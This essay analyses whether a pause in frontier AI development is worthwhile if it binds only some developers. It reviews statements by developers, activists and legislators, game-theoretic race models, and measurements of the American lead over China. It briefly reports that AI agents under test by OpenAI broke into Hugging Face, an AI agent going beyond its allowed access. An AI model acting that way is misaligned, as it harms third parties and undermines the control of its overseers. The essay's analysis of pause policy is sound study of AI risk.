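# Must a pause in AI development bind everyone? The all-or-nothing objection and the risks of partial pauses

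## The objection and its two forms

Proposals to pause AI development concern frontier models, the few AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Few companies can build them, because training one takes an enormous amount of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). A pause would stop the development of more capable frontier models for a set time or until some condition is met, though people could generally go on using existing models. Pacing is a milder course in which developers deliberately slow the growth of capability. Both are meant to gain time, mostly for alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and for governments to write rules.

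The usual objection to a pause in AI development is that it is not worth having unless it binds every major developer. Applied to companies, the objection is that none of them can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Fortune (2026) reported this form after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. President Trump applied the objection to countries, arguing in September that slowing down would let China catch up rapidly. He added that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

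The all-or-nothing objection conflates two claims. The futility claim is that a pause binding only some developers changes nothing, since the rest will build the same systems at nearly the same time. The danger claim is that such a pause leaves the world worse off than no pause. People switch between the two within a sentence, but a policy can't both change nothing and make things worse. The claims also have very different practical implications. If a lone pause is merely futile, a company that stops out of conscience loses money but harms nobody else. If it is dangerous, the companies most worried about AI ought to keep building it because they are worried.

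### Who pauses, and who goes on

A partial pause binds some major developers and leaves others free. This covers three rather different cases. In each, much depends on the lead, which is how much sooner one developer or country reaches a given capability than another.

When one company pauses, it gives up its lead over the next-best laboratory, which may be in the same city and about as careful. When one country pauses by law, all its companies stop together, so none loses ground to a domestic competitor, and the lead at stake is the national one. For the United States, that is mostly the lead over Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes that lead primarily to better access to compute and doubts that it will last. When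 a group of leading countries pauses, only developers outside the group can continue, and the members may be able to slow them by withholding chips. Much then depends on whether China is a member.

A pause is unilateral only when a single company or country stops without a matching commitment from its rivals. An argument against one kind of pause may not apply to another. For example, a company's fear of being overtaken by a laboratory in the same city is no reason to oppose a law that stops both.

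### What the danger claim takes for granted

Someone who calls a partial pause dangerous has to believe roughly five things:

- **Others continue.** The developers left free carry on at about the pace they would have kept anyway, or faster. They don't follow the example, and they don't slow down for want of a leader to copy.
- **They are less careful.** If the free developers took the same precautions as the ones that paused, a change of front-runner would cost the company that lost its place and hardly anyone else.
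- **They can close the lead.** They catch up while the pause lasts, or at least get close enough that the leader has no room for caution later on.
- **Leading matters.** Whoever reaches some level of capability first gains a lasting say over what follows, whether through military power, market position or influence on how others build.
- **The time gained buys nothing that lasts.** The pause yields no safety methods, rules or agreements that survive it, or too few to make up for the lost ground.

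The futility claim rests on fewer assumptions. It requires that others continue, that they can catch up, and that the time gained by pausing brings no lasting benefit. It does not require that the rivals be reckless or that being first confer power.

How much of its lead a developer loses by pausing is partly a matter of arithmetic. If it is L months ahead and stops for P months while its rivals keep their pace, its lead afterwards is L − P. With an eight-month lead and a three-month pause, it resumes five months ahead. With the same lead and a twelve-month pause, a rival catches up after eight months and is four months ahead by the end. Whether rivals can close the lead therefore depends on how long the pause is. Scott Alexander took this reasoning to its extreme in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarized a 2023 debate on pausing among people who all thought AI dangerous.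 If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, he wrote, the right length of pause would be 1.9999 years.

He didn't mean the precision seriously. Nobody knows the size of the lead that well, or when dangerous AI is imminent, and Alexander reports that supporters of this approach want very conservative guesses about both. L − P also doesn't account for when the lead is used. A developer that uses three months of its lead now can't use them later, when the models may be more dangerous and also more useful to study. This is probably the most careful version of the danger claim, since it holds even if the rival never overtakes anyone.

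The premise about carefulness also assumes that a careful developer can succeed. If nobody knows how to build very capable AI safely, a cautious laboratory will get much the same result as a reckless one, and its lead will protect no one from an accident, though it might still matter who holds power in the meantime. Much of the disagreement over partial pauses depends on this assumption. Alexander quotes David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate who favoured regulation, as concluding that most of the differences were about predictions rather than values, with those optimistic about alignment opposing a pause.

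### Why "better if all join" settles little

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a pause would do more good if every major developer took part. It doesn't follow that a pause would do no good unless they all did, though many people draw that conclusion. A little notation shows why the inference is invalid.

The point of agreement is that a pause binding everyone would be better than one binding only some. The futility claim is that a partial pause would make no difference compared with no pause at all, and the danger claim is that it would be worse than no pause. If no pause has a value of 0 and a universal pause has a value of 10, a partial pause could have a value of 4, 0 or −3, and the universal pause would still be better. Agreeing that a universal pause is better therefore doesn't settle whether a partial pause would help, make no difference or do harm.

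The all-or-nothing claim also requires that the value of a pause stay at zero or below until the last major developer joins. Some goods work this way, such as a fence, which holds no sheep if one side is open. Others build up gradually, such as cuts in air pollution, where each country's reduction helps even if its neighbour does nothing. Whether a pause is more like the fence or the pollution cuts is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ between a company, a country and a group of countries.

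One proposal in the 2023 debate would be worth something with a single participant and more with several. In what Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause, the leading laboratory would wait to pause until just before AI becomes dangerous, then spend its lead on safety work. In theory, one laboratory could do this without coordination, though coordinating with other laboratories or governments would buy more time. Two other participants in the debate disagreed along similar lines about treaties. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, thought that most treaties of this sort fail and that a successful one would require some degree of global tyranny, whereas Manheim thought that most do some good without achieving all their aims.

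V(some) could still be negative even if the inference fails, so refuting the inference does not show that a partial pause is a good idea.

### How positions moved between 2023 and 2026

The first widely known demand for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its more than 31,000 signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and if the companies couldn't arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They did not say what a company should do if its rivals refused. The race went on, which The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* attributes to competition between the companies, the need to recover training costs, and China's advances.

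Objections came within months. When the organisers of the 2023 debate looked for someone to defend a plain six-month pause, they found nobody. According to Alexander's summary, one reason was that the companies already needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. Another was compute overhang, which means that chips keep improving during a pause, so developers can make one sudden jump when it ends instead of several small steps. Both objections would apply even to a pause that bound every developer. A different objection was about who takes part. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply, so a pause without strong enforcement would hold them back while less careful companies carried on.

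Belrose's list of predicted harms has the same mixture. Of its ten items, five depend on some countries staying outside:

- illegal laboratories that train on hardware in those countries;
- a drain of the least safety-minded researchers to them;
- opportunistic investment by their governments;
- hostility between the two camps;
- a deadline for ending the pause, set by the outsiders' progress.

The other five, such as loopholes in the definition of a frontier model and a slow approval process for safety research, would also be problems for a universal pause. So even if all ten are right, these five are objections to any pause.

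The best-documented change of mind, or partial change, is that of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company declined to build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement.

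The first two steps are claims that pausing would be futile. The claim that it would be dangerous comes from Amodei's view that democracies must not fall behind autocracies. But in the same passage, he wanted democracies to deny autocracies chips and the machines for making them, which would slow the autocracies by a few years and give the democracies a "buffer" they could use to build more carefully. A group of leading countries could then slow down a little without the agreement of the others. He called this "a slight moderation", but by proposing it he concedes that restraint by some countries can be worthwhile, provided they have a lead.

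Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June and written by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Favaro and Clark thought an effective slowdown would likely be good, but warned that one that simply let "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe, which is the danger claim stated as a possibility. They made a milder claim about a pause by one laboratory, which they said is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less". They argued that it would change which laboratory leads without creating the wider deliberation they thought was missing.

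"Much less" is a weaker claim than "nothing", which many who repeat the argument seem to have in mind. It also assumes that a rival would overtake during the pause, which by the arithmetic above requires a pause longer than the lead. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For a meaningful pause, it wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It also wanted agreement beforehand on what would trigger the pause, what would lift it, and who would judge. Goldstein pointed out that the word "China" does not appear in this analysis, although he regarded Chinese participation as perhaps the greatest obstacle.

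In January Amodei had ruled out even a substantial slowing of AI development, but by September he wanted a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could be catastrophic in more capable systems. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. He insisted that pacing did not mean halting training, and he still thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense at the time, when models were too weak to teach researchers much. He changed his position because his estimate of the danger had gone up, not because he had discovered that autocracies would cooperate, and his three-step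 plan starts with something Anthropic would do alone.

TechRadar reports that Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Amodei had written in the essay that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to set speed limits on AI development and again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on who takes part in a pause. The other two would count just as much against a pause that the whole world had signed, so the all-or-nothing objection is by this point only one part of his case against pausing.

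Amodei also added, in brackets, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a promise to pause unilaterally, whatever rivals do. By his January reasoning, such a pause should be pointless, since others would build the technology nearly as fast. The two positions are perhaps consistent, because if he concluded that nobody could build AI safely, there would be no careful developer whose lead was worth protecting.

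### Who asks for a pause that starts alone

Some advocates say the objection is to a proposal nobody has made. In March 2026 Alexander presented this complaint as a dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on Astral Codex Ten. A supporter proposes a bilateral agreement with China that is transparent and enforceable on both sides. Whatever the supporter says, the opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would hand the future to China. The supporter protests, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and cites three advocates.

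One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of a halt. He writes that he wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt that none is at a disadvantage, rather than for one's own country to stop and fall behind. Another is David Krueger, who spoke at a recent round of protests. In his sequence, company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China agree to one, and an international pause follows. In both cases, a country acting alone only announces that it is willing to halt, which does not reduce its lead.

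Alexander also quotes PauseAI, an activist group with volunteers in more than a dozen countries, whose statements are less consistent. The quotation is accurate. PauseAI's *FAQ* does state that the group is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and that China would need to sign. But in the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) also wrote that "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now", and singled out the United States, or California specifically. In the next paragraph, it added that countries or companies can't be expected to risk their competitive advantage with a long pause unless others do the same, so the pause has to be global. PauseAI (2026) repeated this argument for a global pause in the April 2026 version, and in August the group described its mission as building the political will for one.

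These statements are compatible. A group can think that each country ought to stop now, doubt that any will do so for long, and therefore work for a treaty. Still, the word "primarily" matters in the sentence Alexander quotes, and a critic could have found the unilateral demand in the 2024 proposal.

Senator Bernie Sanders has made the demand much more plainly. In a letter of 10 August 2026, Sanders (2026) asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "Pause AI development", without making this conditional on what others did. He held them to their own promises. OpenAI and Meta had each undertaken in 2025 to halt development if a model reached a critical level of risk without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic had made a similar pledge in 2023, which it rewrote in February 2026. The letter went only to American companies and left out Google and xAI, so full compliance would have produced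 only a partial pause, even within the United States.

On 3 September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced legislation with Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban AI systems surpassing human intelligence and pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also commit the United States to pursuing international agreements and using export controls, but as its sponsors describe it, the domestic pause does not depend on a treaty. Earlier, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders' office had proposed an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres.

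The letter and the September bill came months after Alexander's dialogue, so they don't show that he was wrong when he wrote it. But someone who now raises the danger claim against Sanders is answering a real proposal.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, holds a position that fits neither camp well. He thinks that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so international coordination is probably necessary. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, before any deal exists, both to buy time and to "signal seriousness to China". Negotiators would then try very hard for an agreement while the pause used up part of the American lead. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed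 determined to race regardless, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China.

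## What game theory says about a lone pause

A pause by the leader alone can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how much safer the leader becomes and how much its chance of finishing first falls. In a hypothetical example, a careful leader has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it is the first to build very capable AI, while a less careful rival has a 30% risk if it is first. If the leader has a 90% chance of being first, the total risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.

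The leader then pauses to work on safety, which cuts its own risk to 6%. If its chance of being first stayed the same, the total risk would fall to 8.4%. But the pause also gives the rival time to catch up. If q is the leader's chance of being first after the pause, the total risk is 6% × q + 30% × (1 − q), which is below 12% only if q is above 75%. The pause therefore lowers the total risk if it reduces the leader's chance of being first by less than 15 percentage points. If it reduces that chance by more, the danger claim is correct and the pause makes a catastrophe more likely.

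The leader can lose more ground and still reduce the total risk if the rival also benefits from the safety work. If the leader's findings cut the rival's risk from 30% to 20%, the pause does this as long as q stays above about 57%.

If findings aren't shared, the outcome depends heavily on how careless the rival is. A rival with a 60% risk raises the break-even point to about 83%. If the rival's risk is 10%, the same as the leader's before the pause, the pause can't raise the total risk. At worst, the rival wins and the risk stays at 10%, which is the futility claim. A company pausing among comparably careful competitors is probably closer to this case than a country facing a less careful rival. If the leader learns nothing from the pause, its own risk stays at 10%, so losing any ground to the rival with a 30% risk raises the total risk.

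This arithmetic treats q as fixed, but q depends on what the rival does when it sees the leader stop. It also includes only the risk to the world, whereas a company or government deciding whether to pause cares about what it would gain by winning. Game theorists deal with both problems by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. A lone pause is an equilibrium only if the leader prefers to pause while the rival carries on, and the rival prefers to carry on while the leader pauses. This is a different test from whether the pause makes the world safer.

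### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

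Suppose that enmity is at this maximum, that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The equilibrium risk of disaster is then 1 − 1/n for n teams, or 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More information increases the risk. If two teams know each other's capabilities, it rises to about 67%. This is because the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity level, e, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

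So in this model, a lead allows a team to be cautious, which supports the danger claim's point about the risk of losing one. But the teams choose their precautions once, all at the same time, so no team can stop, let the others see that it has stopped, and wait for their response.

### Two states and a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed, applies similar reasoning to governments. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) wanted to show that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field) can be in a state's own interest.

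The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. The state that wins has a 15% risk of losing control of its AI if it raced and no risk if it paused. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. If either state loses control, both lose C. C can be larger than 1, so a state may fear a catastrophe more than it wants to win.

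Racing also makes a state faster. How much this helps depends on σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If σ is 0.1, racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. Let p be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, s the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and b = (1 − s)/σ. Then a state does best to pause if

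- C ≥ W × (1 − exp(−b)) × (1 − p) / (1 − s) − 1, when its rival pauses;
- C ≥ s × W × (exp(b) − 1) × (1 − p) / (1 − s) − 1, when its rival races.

Which of these conditions each state meets determines which of four "strategic worlds" they are in:

- **Preemption:** the cost of lost control is too low to restrain them, and a race is the only stable outcome.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if the other does and race if the other does, so a mutual pause and a race are both stable.
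- **Subversion:** the frontrunner prefers to pause even though the laggard races, and the laggard prefers to race even though the frontrunner has paused.
- **Safe Harmony:** a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

The next table shows the lowest value of C at which each state pauses, calculated from these formulas with σ = 0.1 and W = 1 (the winner takes everything).

| Choice | States evenly matched | Frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning |
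|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | any cost |
| Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

When C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Evenly matched states are then in the Trust world, where each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the frontrunner instead has the 88% chance of winning, the states are in the Subversion world, and the frontrunner pauses alone out of self-interest. Its chance of winning drops to about 62%, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%, because only a win by the laggard is now dangerous. If C were above 3.6, the laggard would respond to the frontrunner's pause by pausing too.

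This is the clearest case in the literature of a leader gaining from a lone pause, but the result depends heavily on the game's assumptions. Racing is equally risky for both states and a paused state takes no risk, so by the break-even arithmetic above, a lone pause always reduces the total risk. The danger claim can't hold in this game because neither state is more reckless than the other.

The weakest assumption is that a paused state can still win the race and, if it does, builds superintelligence with no risk. This describes slow, perfectly safe development rather than a halt. A frontrunner that had stopped would not keep a 62% chance of winning against a rival that continued for long enough. The game also has only one round, so neither state can watch the other and change course, and it ends when one state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and expect that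 adding more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The evidence suggests growing concern, but it doesn't show whether C is 1 or 10 for any government. The winner's advantage, W, matters as much as the fear. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 halves the value of C at which evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. A president who believes that "whoever wins AI, wins" puts W close to 1.

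*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that enough fear will stop a race. It argues that if the winner gains a sizeable advantage, players will race however large the catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting too unattractive. The disagreement may arise from different assumptions about whether a player can reduce the danger by holding back. In the game between two states it can, because a paused state might still win and would then be safe. But if the rival is certain to run the same risk anyway, holding back doesn't make a player any safer, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision.

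### Restraint without a contract

A leader in the real world can slow down, see what its rival does, and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two firms, each of which chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning roughly the level of AI capability that people know how to handle, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

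There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the chance generally rises as the firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. A firm that is behind adds nothing to the danger, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until its rival catches up. The futility claim is therefore false in this model for at least that long.

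What the firms do in equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single number summarising how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind they mainly study keeps both at a safe pace.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of what the rival does no longer is.

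A racing firm moves faster than a pacing firm by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's progress cancels part of the other's gain, so profits grow faster than if both paced by only (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger exceeds this lower cutoff, both are better off pacing together. But a firm whose rival will race anyway compares the danger with its full gain from keeping up, (1 − g)α, which is the higher cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither wants to pace alone.

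Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold, with an effective hazard of 0.9 and cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The leader slows to the safe pace while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe for good. If the rival never slows down, the leader has gained a short safe interval but lost its lead. Its payoff is then 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing at once, and even that small loss is enough to make a self-interested firm race.

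Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down briefly even against a rival that always races, because the time spent in safety is worth more to it than the ground it loses. The leader therefore has a self-interested reason to slow down alone, though it later goes back to racing.

Firms can keep to a safe pace without a contract if doing so is an equilibrium. In one strategy that supports this equilibrium, each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does and races forever once the other departs from it. This works only if the firms can see each other's progress. Developers often have unreleased models, so a firm could build up a lead in secret before its rival notices. Between the cutoffs, the equilibrium holds only if this delay is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, it holds for any delay. If safety has already fallen far behind at the start, the leader may prefer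 to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to danger in the meantime.

The model's weakest assumption is that safety advances at a fixed speed that neither firm can change. In the model, a leader that pauses can't put its researchers to work on safety or share what they learn, so the main benefit of the pause in the worked example is missing. The main harm is missing too, because a careless firm is no more dangerous than a careful one with the same capability. These omissions bias the answer in opposite directions, and I see no way to tell from the model which matters more.

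Stopping for good is a harder choice than slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can never restart once they stop. When the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Company leaders have described their own positions in similar terms. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed.

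If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and trust each other to act rationally, neither will go beyond a certain level of capability. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see it stop and will then prefer to stop too, so it won't be the only one stopped for long. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster strikes is also an equilibrium. Racing becomes the only equilibrium if each firm thinks it too likely that the other would keep going no matter what.

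### A follower that learns from the leader

None of these models explains why a follower keeps up in the first place. In November 2026 the economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a leading country and a follower that gets much of its progress from the leader through diffusion, the flow of methods, data, model outputs and secrets to those behind. His capability index runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He calls the time between them the takeoff period. If F is the leader's capability and B the follower's, the follower advances at the speed

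dB/dt = a × exp(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − B, 0)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed a, grows at the rate γ as the follower gets more compute, and rises with φ, which measures how much AI of a given capability helps with research. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month.

Diffusion therefore fades as the follower approaches a halted leader, leaving the follower with only its own slower research. The simple L − P rule for a lead after a pause assumes that rivals keep their pace, but this follower slows down. If its own research speed is constant, it needs ln(1 + u)/δ months to catch up, where u is the ratio of diffusion to its own research when the leader halts. In the main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. One equally far behind, but with the leader's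 compute and no reliance on diffusion, needs only 4.4 months.

A second equation gives the hazard, the chance per month that a country's AI program causes a catastrophe:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, the risk per month of having a model of a given capability in existence and use. The step hazard, k × dF/dt, comes from increasing capability, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Accumulated safety knowledge, S, scales down both hazards. A pause removes the step hazard at once, while the state hazard continues but shrinks as safety research adds to S. The same formula applies to the follower, which learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate.

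These are calibrated scenarios, not estimates. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and fitted the equations to match. The 12-month catch-up time is therefore an assumption of the model. The fit implies a follower that initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and whose own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. If diffusion supplied only 41%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months. How much real followers depend on the leader has to be measured.

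In the part of the model about lone pauses, the follower always races, and only the leader chooses how to use its compute. The outcome is the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The table shows some of the results, with the last two columns rounded.

| What the leader does | Global risk | Starting with the leader | Starting with the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
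| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Holds capability research at 5% of compute and safety at 25% | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Uses only older models to help with its research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Slows down to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

A 12-month pause by both countries would bring the global risk to 27%, so in this scenario the leader gets nearly all of that benefit by pausing alone. It can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, but a mutual pause could continue. The risk also depends heavily on how the leader uses the time, since a 12-month pause in which all the compute goes to customers leaves it at 71%.

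The last two rows of the table are the strongest support for the danger claim in any of these models. Global risk rises when a developer must use older models in its research or keep its monthly risk under a ceiling, even though these rules cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 68% and 65%, respectively, if the follower is ignored. Global risk rises because the rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when capability and monthly hazard are both high. The follower keeps racing and can catch up with very capable models and less safety knowledge, which exposes the world to two dangerous programs at once. Holding research at a steady low level spreads the delay over the whole takeoff and avoids most of this problem.

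In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a lone pause is the very start of the takeoff. This is a problem for the surgical pause, which comes late by design. But AI already automates machine learning engineering by the start of the takeoff, so this may not be far from the moment that supporters of a surgical pause have in mind. The best time also depends on the speed of progress. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best lone pause starts after nearly 15 months and leaves a global risk of 49%, compared with 87% in a race.

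A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the main scenario, this takes less than 1% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed, though its lead still shrinks. The leader can also slow the follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, lets the leader pause for 13.4 months and lowers the risk to 24%. Halving diffusion, as better security might, allows a 15.2-month pause and lowers the risk to 18%. These figures are most relevant to a group of leading countries that can restrict both, but Gan doesn't model what the restrictions would cost or whether they would work.

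Gan uses national payoffs only to analyze agreements and how long they could hold. Each country gets 3.2 if it advances while the other pauses, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. These payoffs are assumptions, so they are not evidence that pausing alone really is the worst outcome for a country. They also reflect fairly mild risks. When Gan substituted the risks from his own scenario, where a race carries an 80% risk, the leader preferred to keep waiting while its rival advanced rather than restart the race. As in the other two models, a leader that fears a catastrophe enough can prefer to hold back even if its rival does not.

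The weakest assumption in the results on lone pauses is that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes the takeoff, for example because it uses its AI to stop the other's program safely. If both programs run to completion instead, a 12-month lone pause is close to futile. It lowers the global risk only from 99% in a race to 94%, because the follower still goes through the most dangerous stage with poor safety practices. The risk after the pause would be 62% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and 47% if it kept its slower program but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress.

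## Measurements of the lead and of how fast followers catch up

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The danger claim assumes that developers who carry on will soon catch one that stops. For countries, the best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It finds that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in those years was American.

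Epoch AI scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one number. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long it has been since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The maximum lag of 14 months comes from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

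Dating models by their public release probably understates the American lead. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Its author adds two months to account for this, which would make the lead about nine months. This adjustment is a personal estimate, and nobody outside the companies can measure the delay well.

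The measured lead also depends on the test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported in June 2026 that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment had found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be training their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to.

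Some estimates are much lower. In April 2026 an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief put the gap at two to three months, but gave no method. War on the Rocks cites a Stanford report in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. That percentage doesn't show how many months the lead is, and voters comparing two answers may not notice the differences that matter in long or difficult work.

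The UK's AI Security Institute provides better evidence that the gap shrank. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute found leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI likewise finds that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

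*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. These measurements are all backward-looking, because they give the age of the American models that China has already matched. Someone planning a pause needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long China would take to match the newest American model. That gap can be longer. The open-weight models that were four months behind were also 8 ECI points behind. By Epoch AI's figures, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a follower moving at that pace would need almost seven months to gain 8 points.

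Forecasts for one model support the same conclusion. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, unsettled American AI policy from April 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu promised an equivalent by the end of the year, while the think tank IAPS expected one by February 2027. These dates imply a lag of roughly eight to ten months from April.

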